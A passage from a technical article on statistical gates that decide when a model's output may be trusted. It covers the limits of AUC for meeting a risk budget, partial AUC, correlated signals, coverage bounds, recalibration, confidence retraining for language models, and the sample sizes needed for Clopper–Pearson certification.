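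If $m > 0$ (an AUC above 0.5), this grows without limit as $t$ rises. The ROC curve is therefore infinitely steep at the origin, so any budget above 0 has a threshold that meets it.

How many inputs pass at that threshold is another matter. An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to $m = 0.742$. With $\pi = 0.16$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the ratio TPR/FPR reaches 21 at $t = 4.24$, where TPR is about 0.023% and FPR is about 0.0011%. Coverage is

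$$0.16 \times 0.000231 + 0.84 \times 0.000011 = 0.000046,$$

or about 5 inputs in 100,000. Among a million inputs the gate would pass 46, of which 9 would be unsafe.

A threshold that meets the budget in the equal-variance model may therefore be impossible to find in practice. Uddin and colleagues had about 300 calibration examples per dataset, and fewer than one in 70 calibration sets of that size would contain any input that scores above 4.24. So the model is consistent with their gates' failure at $\tau = -1$, where the median AUC was also 0.70, even though the budget can be met in the model.

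The result depends heavily on the two standard deviations being equal. Gneiting and Vogel give a formula for the AUC of normal scores with any pair of standard deviations. We use it to construct three gates, each with an AUC of 0.70. The table compares them at $\pi = 0.16$ and $\alpha = 0.2$.

| Spread of safe scores compared with unsafe scores | Highest TPR/FPR | Largest coverage within budget |
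| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times as wide | unlimited | 3.3% |
| equal | unlimited | 0.005% |
| two thirds as wide | 1.9 | 0 |

The highest scores belong almost entirely to safe inputs when the safe scores are more spread out, but mostly to unsafe inputs when the unsafe scores are more spread out. In the second case, TPR/FPR peaks at a much looser threshold, where about 24% of unsafe inputs pass, and its peak of 1.9 is far below 21. The ROC curve is not concave when the spreads are unequal, and this gate's TPR/FPR does not peak at the origin.

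Comparing the highest TPR/FPR at any threshold with $C$ determines whether the budget can be met. On a concave curve, this highest ratio is the slope at the origin, which the AUC doesn't determine. The highest ratio therefore gives a necessary and sufficient condition, although Uddin and colleagues say that no single number can. Their claim is true of the AUC. However, the highest ratio is very hard to measure. In a sample, it is infinite whenever the top-scoring example is safe, which at $\pi = 0.16$ would happen 16% of the time even if the scores were random.

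### Does this happen with real models?

At $\tau = 0.5$, the gates that Uddin and colleagues trained had a median AUC of 0.57, well below the bound of 0.76, yet they passed 24% of inputs on average. According to the counts in their significance tests, the gates passed inputs on only 14 of the 35 datasets, so coverage on those 14 must have averaged about 61%. Probably close to 80% or more of the inputs in those datasets were safe, so little or no gating was needed. Uddin and colleagues instead attribute the result to local steepness, with the threshold isolating a small group of mostly safe inputs, but that doesn't fit with coverage of 61%.

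*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two FDA-cleared AI systems for breast-cancer screening on the same 1,000 mammograms. Each system can mark a mammogram as cancer-free or leave it to a radiologist. Here, a safe input is a mammogram without cancer. At the strictest setting the risk budget was 0, so no mammogram with cancer could be marked cancer-free. At that setting, the system with an AUC of 0.928 marked 167 mammograms as cancer-free, and the system with a lower AUC of 0.882 marked 290, a difference of 123 (95% confidence interval 87 to 150). The system with the higher AUC had the advantage when the required reliability was below 95%.

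With a budget of 0, however, each system's threshold depends on a single image, the cancer it gave the lowest risk score. One more cancer with a very low score could have erased much of the second system's lead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds this strict depend on very few cases and may be unstable in ways their confidence intervals don't capture. The reversal is good evidence that AUC can rank two systems wrongly for a strict budget, but weaker evidence that the second system would keep its lead in another hospital.

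They also simulated two models with nearly identical AUCs of 0.960. At the strictest setting, the region where the model must defer to a human covered an area of 0.709 on the ROC plot for one model and 0.344 for the other. In another pair, with AUCs of 0.768 and 0.780, the first model was good at confirming disease and the second at ruling it out. AUC combines these two abilities, although a gate needs only one of them.

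AUC is still informative, and it can be a better guide than overall accuracy, which corresponds to $\pi$. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compares image classifiers that may decline to answer. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it couldn't exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM did so at every coverage below 50%. EfficientNet-V2-XL's AUC for telling its right answers from its wrong ones was also the lowest of all the classifiers tested.

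*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. Some detectors had a high AUC but caught few attacks when the threshold allowed few false alarms. A detector's performance at that end of its ROC curve can differ from its performance at the other end, where it catches nearly all attacks. Whether a gate stays within its risk budget depends on this second end, because the attacks the detector misses are the unsafe inputs that pass.

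### Partial AUC

A common remedy is to measure the area under only the relevant part of the curve. The *partial AUC* up to a false positive rate $\beta$ is the integral of $\mathrm{TPR}(u)$ from 0 to $\beta$. Dividing it by $\beta$ gives the average TPR over that range.

The proof of the $C/2$ bound carries over. If no threshold meets the budget, then $\mathrm{TPR}(u) < Cu$ for all $u$ between 0 and $\beta$, so

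$$\frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^\beta \mathrm{TPR}(u)\,du < \frac{C\beta}{2}.$$

An average TPR of at least $C\beta/2$ is therefore enough to guarantee a workable threshold. With $\beta = 1$ this is the $C/2$ bound, but a small $\beta$ makes it useful for large $C$. At $C = 21$ and $\beta = 0.01$, an average TPR of 10.5% is enough.

The three gates with an AUC of 0.70 have very different average TPRs over this range. The gate with widely spread safe scores averages 13%, which is enough to meet the condition. The equal-variance gate averages 3.2% and the last one 0.2%. The condition is sufficient but still not necessary, since the equal-variance gate fails it and can in theory meet the budget. However, that gate would pass too few inputs to be useful.

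The operator has to choose $\beta$. According to *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, comparisons based on partial AUC can depend strongly on the chosen range and may have too little statistical power. With 300 calibration examples and $\pi = 0.16$, about 252 are unsafe, so an FPR of up to 1% covers only two or three of them. A larger $\beta$ uses more data but also includes parts of the curve irrelevant to the strictest thresholds.

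As a compromise, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the area under the ROC curve for FPR from 0.001 to 0.1, with FPR on a logarithmic scale. This scale gives the range from 0.001 to 0.01 as much weight as the range from 0.01 to 0.1. The area is also less noisy than TPR at a single threshold.

Partial AUC can also be the training objective. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) develops classifiers that maximise it over a chosen range of FPR. This is harder than maximising the full AUC, because the classifier's own ranking determines which unsafe inputs fall within the range. It may still be worthwhile for a gate with a strict budget, since ordinary training also optimises the ranking of inputs that will never pass.

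### Adding a second signal

If no threshold reaches $C$, the operator can look for more information about each input. Suppose two signals $a$ and $b$ are independent given the label: among safe inputs, knowing one doesn't help to predict the other, and the same holds among unsafe inputs. Then their likelihood ratios multiply:

$$\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(a,b)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(a,b)} = \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(a)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(a)}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(b)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(b)}.$$

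If two yes/no checks each approve 50% of safe inputs and 10% of unsafe ones, each has a ratio of 5 and an AUC of 0.70. At $\pi = 0.16$, a gate that uses one check passes 800 safe inputs and 840 unsafe ones out of 10,000, so more than half of what it passes is unsafe. If the gate requires both approvals, and the checks are independent given the label, it passes 25% of the safe inputs and 1% of the unsafe ones. The ratio is then $5 \times 5 = 25$, above the required 21. The gate passes 400 safe inputs and 84 unsafe ones, so its coverage is 4.8% and its violation rate is 17.4%.

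If the operator scores inputs by the number of approvals, the combined gate has an AUC of 0.80. The gate succeeds even though this is far below 0.976, the AUC that would guarantee success.

The margin disappears quickly if the checks make the same mistakes. Suppose their approvals have correlation $\rho$ both among safe inputs and among unsafe ones. The share of inputs approved by both checks is then $0.25 + 0.25\rho$ for safe inputs and $0.01 + 0.09\rho$ for unsafe ones.

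| Correlation $\rho$ | TPR | FPR | TPR/FPR | $V$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.05 | 23.8% | 0.55% | 43 | 10.8% |
| 0 | 25% | 1% | 25 | 17.4% |
| 0.05 | 26.3% | 1.45% | 18 | 22.5% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 2.8% | 10.7 | 32.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 51.2% |

A correlation of 0.025 is enough to push the risk above the 20% budget. Positive correlation raises TPR a little, but it raises FPR by a much larger factor because FPR starts at only 1%.

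Strong dependence occurs in practice. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) examines two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome, a short thigh bone and a short upper-arm bone. The two signs often lead to the same wrong diagnosis. Among unaffected pregnancies, the odds of seeing one sign were about 22 times as high when the other was present, and among affected pregnancies about 61 times as high. If the two checks in the example were this dependent, with safe inputs corresponding to affected pregnancies, requiring both approvals would give a ratio of about 8. An operator who multiplied the two checks' ratios would get 25, about three times too high.

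Small correlations between signals can also lower a gate's accuracy when it combines many of them. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* models a panel of 40 blood markers, each of which detects 32% of cancers at a false positive rate of 5%. If the markers are independent, the panel detects at least 99% of cancers at an overall false positive rate of 1%. An average correlation of 0.05 between markers lowers this to 94%, and 0.15 lowers it to 84%.

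*Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUC of the best weighted sum of normally distributed signals. If two signals have the same AUC and their correlation $\rho$ is the same in both classes, the combined AUC is $\Phi\big(m/\sqrt{1+\rho}\big)$, where $m$ is again the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The table applies this formula to two signals with an AUC of 0.70 each. The last column gives the coverage the combined gate can reach at $\pi = 0.16$ with a 20% budget.

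| Correlation $\rho$ | Combined AUC | Largest coverage within budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.85 | 3.8% |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.005% |

An independent second signal raises the AUC by only 0.07 but multiplies coverage by about 85. An operator who judged it by the gain in AUC might well decide it wasn't worth collecting.

Positive correlation between two signals can help the gate when one signal is much weaker than the other. By the formula of Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues, adding a second signal that is useless on its own (AUC 0.5) raises the combined AUC from 0.70 to 0.73 if its correlation with the first is 0.5. The second signal helps because it carries information about the first signal's errors, which the gate can subtract.

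Choosing signals by their individual AUCs can be a mistake, because a gate gains most from a signal that errs on different inputs from the ones the gate already misclassifies. Two scores computed from the same features will often rate the same unsafe inputs as safe. Fitting one model to both signals at least accounts for this overlap, whereas multiplying their separate likelihood ratios counts the shared evidence twice.

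## How many inputs can the gate pass within the budget?

A gate with a workable threshold may pass half of all inputs or only five in 100,000. In their third theorem, Uddin and colleagues propose a minimum coverage in terms of the AUC, $\pi$ and $\alpha$, but the theorem is false because one inequality in its proof points the wrong way. Reversing that inequality gives an upper limit on coverage, and a different argument gives a lower limit.

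Coverage is largest at the loosest threshold that still meets the budget. Suppose $C > 1$, so that passing everything exceeds the budget. As the operator loosens the threshold, $V$ moves continuously along the ROC curve, so at the loosest workable threshold it equals $\alpha$ exactly. Let $c$ be the coverage there, $T$ the TPR and $u$ the FPR, so that $T = Cu$. The safe inputs that pass make up $(1-\alpha)c$ of all inputs, and they also make up $\pi T$. Therefore

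$$c = T \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\alpha}.$$

The last factor is the coverage ceiling. A gate that passes 70% of the safe inputs at this threshold reaches 70% of the ceiling, so what remains is to find out how the AUC restricts $T$. (If many inputs have tied scores, the gate may have to pass a random part of a tied group to reach this point.)

### A theorem with a reversed inequality

Theorem 3 of Uddin and colleagues covers concave ROC curves with $C > 1$ and an AUC, $A$, of at least $1 - 1/(2C)$. It states that

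$$c \ge \min\left\{1,\ \frac{(2A-1)(1-\pi)}{(C-1)\,\alpha}\right\}.$$

The proof compares the ROC curve with two straight segments, one from the origin to $(u, Cu)$ and one from there to $(1, 1)$. A concave curve through these three points lies on or above the segments, so its area is at least theirs:

$$A \ge \frac{1 + (C-1)u}{2}.$$

This step is correct, and solving it for $u$ gives $u \le (2A-1)/(C-1)$. Uddin and colleagues write $\ge$ instead, then multiply by $(1-\pi)/\alpha$ to turn $u$ into coverage.

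The case of a perfect gate shows that the theorem is wrong. With $\pi = 0.66$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $A = 1$, $C$ is 2.06 and the fraction in the theorem is 1.6, which implies full coverage. But passing every input gives $V = 0.34$, which exceeds the budget of 0.2. Within this budget, a gate can pass at most 82.5% of inputs.

The theorem also fails for less extreme gates. At $A = 1 - 1/(2C)$, the lowest AUC it covers, the guaranteed coverage equals the ceiling. The guarantee rises with AUC, so at every higher AUC it is more than any gate can achieve. At $A = 0.80$ in the same example, the guaranteed coverage is 96%. A gate that passed 962 of 1,000 inputs would have to let through at least 302 of the 340 unsafe ones, for a violation rate of at least 31%. Uddin and colleagues also claim that a two-segment curve attains their bound, but for $A > 1 - 1/(2C)$ such a curve would need a TPR greater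 than 1.

The mistake doesn't affect the guarantee on $V$, because the operator chooses the threshold from labelled data, not from this formula. But the formula overstates how often the gated model could replace the fallback, which affects the decision whether to build the gate. This matters more for language models, to which Uddin and Bauer adapt the framework, because the purpose there is to send fewer queries to the expensive model.

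### Bounds that do hold

With the inequality the right way round, and $C$ written out in terms of $\pi$ and $\alpha$, the proof gives an upper bound for concave curves with $C > 1$:

$$c \le \frac{(2A-1)\,\pi(1-\pi)}{1-\pi-\alpha}.$$

The ceiling also applies, and the two limits are equal at $A = 1 - 1/(2C)$. This formula is stricter below that AUC, and the ceiling is stricter above it.

At $\pi = 0.66$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and an AUC of 0.57, coverage can't exceed 22%. A gate reaches this limit if its top group holds about 180 safe and 45 unsafe inputs out of 1,000 and it scores the other 775 at random. Another concave gate with the same AUC may have no workable threshold at all. (The 24% average coverage that Uddin and colleagues measured at this median AUC is no contradiction. The bound applies to each dataset separately, and on some datasets little or no gating was needed.)

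The lower bound that follows is our own derivation, not a published result. When an ROC curve is concave, some straight line through $(u, T)$ has the whole curve on or below it. Call its slope $s$. The TPR can't exceed 1 either, so the area above the curve includes the triangle enclosed by this line, the left edge of the plot and the top edge. The line meets the left edge at height $T - su$. The triangle's height is therefore $1 - T + su$, and its base is that height divided by $s$. Since the area above the curve is $1 - A$,

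$$1 - A \;\ge\; \frac{(1-T+su)^2}{2s} \;\ge\; 2u(1-T) = \frac{2T(1-T)}{C}.$$

The second step uses the inequality $(x+y)^2 \ge 4xy$. The resulting bound is $T(1-T) \le C(1-A)/2$, so when $A$ is high, $T$ must be near 0 or 1.

An AUC above $1 - 1/(2C)$ rules out the low values. The slope $s$ can't exceed $C$, since otherwise the line would pass below the origin. If $T$ is less than one half, the triangle is smallest at $s = C$, where its area is $1/(2C)$, and then $A$ can't exceed $1 - 1/(2C)$. So $T$ must be at least the larger root of the quadratic, and multiplying by the ceiling gives

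$$c \;\ge\; \frac{\pi}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 2C(1-A)}}{2}.$$

This also holds when $A = 1 - 1/(2C)$. If a concave curve with that AUC had no workable threshold beyond $T = 1/2$, it would have to be the line of slope $C$ capped at 1, but that line has a workable threshold at $T = 1$. A concave gate that meets the AUC condition therefore reaches at least half the ceiling.

At an AUC of 0.80, with $\pi = 0.66$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the largest share of inputs a gate can pass within the budget lies between 58.5% and 82.5%. Out of 1,000 inputs, the gate at the lower end ranks 277 of the 660 safe ones above all the others. Next come 383 safe and 234 unsafe inputs in random order, followed by the remaining 106 unsafe ones. This gate can pass the first group and half of the second, a total of 585 inputs, of which 117 are unsafe. The gate at the upper end ranks all 660 safe inputs and 165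 unsafe ones above the rest, and can pass all 825 even though it orders them only a little better than chance. It passes 240 more inputs than the first gate at the same AUC.

The next table gives the bounds at other AUCs for the same $\pi$ and $\alpha$.

| AUC | Lower bound, any curve | Lower bound, concave curve | Upper bound, concave curve | Promised by Theorem 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
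| 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 22% | not covered |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 64% | not covered |
| 0.76 | 9% | 46% | 82.5% | 83% |
| 0.80 | 35% | 58.5% | 82.5% | 96% |
| 0.90 | 63% | 73% | 82.5% | 100% |
| 1.00 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 100% |

For concave curves, the guaranteed coverage jumps from 0 to half the ceiling as the AUC crosses 0.757. An AUC estimate from a few hundred examples can easily be off by more than 0.01, so a gate with an estimated AUC of 0.76 could still have no guaranteed coverage.

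If $C$ is below 2 and $A$ is above $C/2$, the lower bound improves slightly, because the curve must also end at $(1, 1)$. The bound becomes $u \ge (2A-1)/(2A-2+C)$, and coverage is $u(1-\pi)/\alpha$. At $\pi = 0.74$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and an AUC of 0.80, this raises the guaranteed coverage from 76.9% to 77.6%.

For curves that aren't concave, the lower bound is weaker. TPR is then at most $T$ up to a false positive rate of $u$, stays below the line of slope $C$ from there to $1/C$, and is at most 1 afterwards. Adding up the three areas gives $A \le 1 - (1-T^2)/(2C)$, so

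$$T \ge \sqrt{1 - 2C(1-A)}.$$

This is where the table's second column comes from.

The upper bound can fail when the ROC curve is not concave. If the gate that puts 660 safe and 165 unsafe inputs at the top ranks those 165 unsafe inputs above all the safe ones, its AUC is 0.515, barely above chance. A threshold below the whole group still gives 82.5% coverage within budget. The repair from the previous section, which merges score bands that are in the wrong order, makes this curve concave and raises its AUC to 0.757. The upper bound is valid for any gate when it is calculated from the AUC after that repair.

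### Why rescaling the scores barely helps

Recalibration rescales scores to match the actual chance that an input is safe. The usual measure of its success is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, inputs are grouped into bins by score. The ECE is the average gap between a bin's average score and its share of safe inputs, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin.

Good calibration doesn't require good ranking. If 70% of inputs are safe and a gate gives every input a score of 0.7, its ECE is 0 and its AUC is 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models that state a constant confidence. Halving all of a calibrated gate's scores makes them miscalibrated but doesn't change the ranking. A threshold of 0.3 on the new scores passes the same inputs that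 a threshold of 0.6 passed before. The ROC curve stays the same, and so does $C$, which depends only on $\pi$ and $\alpha$, so the largest coverage within budget can't change.

Calibration matters when an operator sets the threshold directly from the scores instead of choosing it on labelled data. With calibrated scores, passing every input that scores at least $1-\alpha$ keeps $V$ within the budget, but it can pass fewer inputs than the budget allows, because the budget limits the average risk across passed inputs. In the earlier table of 1,000 inputs, 93% of the top band and 79% of the second band are safe. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a cut-off of 80% would pass only the top band, which is 22.5% of inputs. Passing both bands raises coverage to 58% with a violation rate of 15.5%, still within the 20% budget.

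Uddin and colleagues tested three recalibration methods on their gates. Beta calibration and temperature scaling map old scores to new ones with a smooth curve, while isotonic regression uses a step function that never decreases. The team fitted each method on separate validation data, so the calibration set stayed untouched, and then chose the threshold as before. The table gives averages over the 35 datasets at a 20% budget.

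| Recalibration | ECE at $\tau = 1$ | Coverage at $\tau = 0.5$ | at $\tau = 1$ | at $\tau = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.184 | 24.3% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| beta | 0.060 | 24.3% | 42.1% | 65.1% |
| temperature | 0.071 | 24.3% | 42.1% | 64.4% |
| isotonic | 0.048 | 21.6% | 39.8% | 62.2% |

Beta calibration cut the error at $\tau = 1$ by two thirds, and coverage fell slightly. Uddin and colleagues attribute the fall to recalibration removing some borderline unsafe inputs whose original scores were too high. But lowering scores removes no inputs if the threshold moves down with them. A rescaling that preserves the order of the scores should leave coverage unchanged, as beta calibration and temperature scaling did at $\tau = 0.5$. The small losses at the other tolerances probably come from the search for a threshold. If the search uses a fixed list of values, rescaling changes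 which groups of inputs those values can separate.

Isotonic regression had the lowest calibration error and the lowest coverage at all three tolerances. It gives groups of inputs the same score, so a threshold has to accept or reject each group as a whole. Rabanser and Papernot warn against histogram binning, another recalibration method, for a similar reason. It replaces the scores in a wide interval with a single value, which discards their order.

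Temperature scaling can change how a classifier ranks inputs by confidence when it has more than two classes. The method divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Suppose one rival class is 2 points behind the winner on one image, and two rivals are each 3 points behind on another. The classifier's confidence is 0.88 on the first image and 0.91 on the second. Dividing the raw outputs by 2 changes these to 0.73 and 0.69, which reverses the order. Rabanser and Papernot note that such reordering can bring small gains. A gate has only two classes, safe and unsafe, so temperature scaling can't reorder its inputs.

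Uddin and colleagues attribute the distance between their gate's 44.6% coverage at $\tau = 1$ and the 74% of inputs that are safe mainly to weak ranking, and the upper bound supports them. At the average $\pi$ of 0.74 and the median AUC of 0.58, a concave gate can't pass more than 51%. At $\tau = 0$ they place more of the blame on calibration. Only 0.3% of inputs passed there, although 43% were safe, and they say that poorly calibrated scores made the threshold unstable. But with $\pi = 0.43$ and an AUC of 0.54, the upper bound is 5%, so even perfect calibration could have recovered very little. (These figures use averages over datasets, and individual datasets will differ.)

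### Where the missing coverage goes

Even the best ranking that the features allow usually falls short of a perfect gate. Fix the coverage, and compare the share of passed inputs that are safe under three rankings: a perfect one, the best one possible from the gate's features, and the gate's own. The gate's total shortfall is the sum of two differences:

$$(\text{perfect} - \text{best possible}) + (\text{best possible} - \text{actual}).$$

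The first difference exists because the features don't fully determine which inputs are safe. The second is *ranking error*, the loss from passing the wrong inputs when the same features allow a better ranking. In the earlier example, the gate passes 58% of inputs and 84.5% of those are safe, compared with 100% for a perfect gate. If the best ranking from the same features reached 90%, 10 points of the shortfall would be due to the features and 5.5 to ranking error. Recalibration that keeps the inputs in the same order doesn't change either difference.

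Rabanser and Papernot study classifiers that may decline to answer. They call the total shortfall the *selective-classification gap* and bound it by a sum of terms. The sum includes ranking error, noise in the outcome, and *approximation error*, which is the loss from a model too simple to learn the best rule. It also includes a term for finite data, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test examples, and a last term for imperfect training and changes in the inputs.

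Their printed definition of approximation error is faulty, though. For a task with labels 0 and 1, it compares the classifier's chance of being right with the chance that the label is 1. A classifier that always answers 1 then has no approximation error, even if the label is 1 only 10% of the time. At 10% coverage, a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy and this classifier gives 10%, a gap of 90 points. Under their bound, the gap could be at most 10 points, all of it from noise. The bound holds if approximation error is instead defined as how far the classifier's chance of being right falls below the best achievable chance.

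The experiments don't depend on that definition. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot compared four confidence scores for each of three networks. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap most. This ensemble can reorder inputs because its members disagree more on some images than on others. A training method that relabels uncertain examples slightly reduced both the calibration error and the gap.

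They also suggest testing for remaining ranking error by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, a better ranking is available. An operator can test a gate the same way, by training a more flexible classifier on the same features and safety labels. Uddin and colleagues conclude that more coverage would require a stronger gate than their logistic regression, but an AUC of 0.58 is equally consistent with features that contain little more to learn. Rabanser and Papernot concede that the parts of the gap also interact. A larger network often reduces both approximation error and ranking error, so it isn't always possible to tell which one caused a shortfall.

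### Retraining the confidence score

Wang and colleagues greatly increased coverage through what they call calibration. They study language models that generate an answer to a question and then a statement of confidence in it. The same limits on coverage apply to a threshold on this confidence, although it isn't strictly a gate.

The three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers to training questions, and were often highly confident in wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can reward accurate confidence, for example by subtracting from the reward the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). But the model learns only from the confidence values it produces, and it rarely produces low ones.

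Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model before the usual reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of right answers to that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The training data contain equal numbers of answers for each target value, so low confidence is no longer rare.

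They tried this with five existing reinforcement-learning methods on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Each arrow in the table goes from a method's result on its own to its result after fine-tuning. Calibration error and AUC are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks. Certified coverage is the share of questions answered at the loosest threshold that passed a statistical test for a 10% risk budget, with 95% confidence.

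| Method | ECE | AUC | Certified coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 31.4% → 62.6% |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 28.8% → 66.1% |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0% → 52.3% |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 1.6% → 33.3% |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0% → 49.2% |

The ranking improved in all five cases, so these results don't contradict the argument about rescaling. CoCA is the clearest case, because its coverage rose from none of the questions to more than half while its calibration error hardly fell. Higher accuracy explains little of the gain. For RLCR, average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%, which would raise the ceiling by about two points.

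The retraining also reduced ties among confidence scores. RLCR alone used about 16 different values per benchmark, and the three most common accounted for 68% of answers. With scores that coarse, moving the threshold one step can add a large group of answers and exceed the budget. After fine-tuning, the model used about 87 values, and the top three accounted for 21% of answers. However, more distinct values don't guarantee a better order. When Wang and colleagues left out the balancing of targets, the fine-tuned model used about 22 values instead of 86, but its AUC was slightly higher, at 0.82 against 0.80. Their coverage results don't separate the effect of finer scores from that of better ordering.

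At a 20% budget, RLCR's coverage rose only from 86.4% to 88.6%. Perfect ranking would have covered 82.0% of questions at a 10% budget, which implies that about 74% of the answers were right. With $\pi = 0.74$, $C$ is 3.2 at the 10% budget and only 1.4 at the 20% budget, where a mediocre ranking was already good enough. At $C = 3.2$ the AUC condition is 0.84, and RLCR's average AUC rose from just below that to just above it. For a concave curve with the new AUC, our lower bound on coverage is about 55%, and the certified 62.6% lies between that and the 82.0% ceiling. This comparison is rough because the AUC is averaged over benchmarks, while the coverage is computed on all the questions pooled together.

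On eight general-reasoning benchmarks, fine-tuning without reinforcement learning cut the calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.61. An operator who looked only at calibration would have taken this for an improvement. Adding reinforcement learning raised the AUC to between 0.63 and 0.74, depending on the method. At a 20% budget, certified coverage on these benchmarks was 0 for all five methods used alone and between 17% and 23% after fine-tuning.

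Wang and colleagues also used the confidence scores to decide which mathematics questions to pass to a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Flash. Here the budget limited the share of all questions that the small model got wrong but the stronger model would have got right. With a 2% limit, the small model kept 61% of questions instead of 54% under RLCR, and 67% instead of 17% under DCPO.

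## How many labelled examples does a guarantee need?

The limits so far concern the true violation rate $V$, which the operator has to estimate from the calibration set. Because a lucky sample can make $V$ look too low, the operator usually computes an upper bound on $V$ from the number of unsafe inputs that pass, and *certifies* a threshold only if the bound is at most the risk budget $\alpha$.

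### From a count to an upper bound

Suppose a gate with one fixed threshold passes 100 calibration inputs, and 10 of them are unsafe. The observed unsafe rate is 10%, but the true rate could be higher. The table gives the chance of seeing 10 or fewer unsafe inputs among 100 for several true rates.

| True violation rate | Chance of 10 or fewer unsafe |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 58% |
| 12% | 33% |
| 15% | 9.9% |
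| 20% | 0.6% |

The Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, is the rate at which this chance has fallen to the failure probability $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ it is 0.150. For $k$ unsafe inputs among $n$ passed ones, the bound is the value of $u$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

A threshold is certified only if its count is so low that a true rate of exactly $\alpha$ would produce a count that low with probability at most $\delta$. Such counts are even less likely when the true rate is above $\alpha$, so the chance of certifying a threshold whose true rate is above $\alpha$ is at most $\delta$.

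The operator can check the bound against the budget without solving the equation. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Available Guardrails* that the bound is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the sum above, with $\alpha$ in place of $u$, is at most $\delta$. With a 20% budget and 100 passed inputs, the sum is 8.0% if 14 of them are unsafe and 12.9% if 15 are, so the threshold can let through at most 14 unsafe inputs.

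The formula assumes the labels are independent, but real labels often come in clusters. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.45 between errors on the same problem, with an average of 4.74 answers per problem. The standard correction for clustered samples makes 100 such answers equivalent to about 37 independent ones.

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, found a similar effect in data that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from receipts. Errors on the same receipt tended to occur together, which roughly halved the effective sample size. Allowing for this lowered certified coverage from 17.1% to 14.0%. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated agents that take 20 actions per task and avoided the problem by calibrating on one random action from each task.

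### The fewest examples that can certify a budget

The best possible result is that none of the passed inputs is unsafe. If the true rate were $\alpha$, this would happen with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. Setting that to at most $\delta$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a 20% budget needs at least 11 passed examples, a 5% budget needs 45, and a 1% budget needs 230. For a small budget $\alpha$, the minimum is about $2.3/\alpha$, so halving the budget doubles it. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 also doubles the minimum, but makes a misleading certificate ten times rarer.

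Each unsafe input that the gate passes raises the number of passed examples needed for the guarantee. At a 20% risk budget, the guarantee needs 18 passed examples if one is unsafe, 25 if two are and 32 if three are.

These numbers count only passed inputs, so the operator divides them by coverage to find how many examples to collect. With a gate that passes 5% of inputs, the operator needs 220 examples to get 11 passed ones on average, and about 305 for a 90% chance of at least 11. If labels are expensive and the threshold is already fixed, the operator can score all 220 examples first and label only the 11 or so that pass.

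The earlier equal-variance gate passes about 5 inputs in 100,000 at its workable threshold, so collecting 11 passed examples would take around 240,000 inputs. The true violation rate among passed inputs at that threshold is 20%, so all 11 would be safe only 8.6% of the time.

Uddin and colleagues' advice to make the calibration set much larger than $1/\alpha$ should apply to the examples that pass the gate, not to the whole set. They describe their 300 calibration examples per dataset as comfortably enough, pointing out that if all 300 pass and none is unsafe, the bound is 0.76%, which is within a 1% budget. But a gate that passes every example filters nothing out. At the 24% coverage they measured for $\tau = 0.5$, about 72 of the 300 examples pass, and the bound can't be lower than 3.1% even if all 72 are safe.

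### Why the Hoeffding bound needs more

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that is easier to compute:

$$V \le \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

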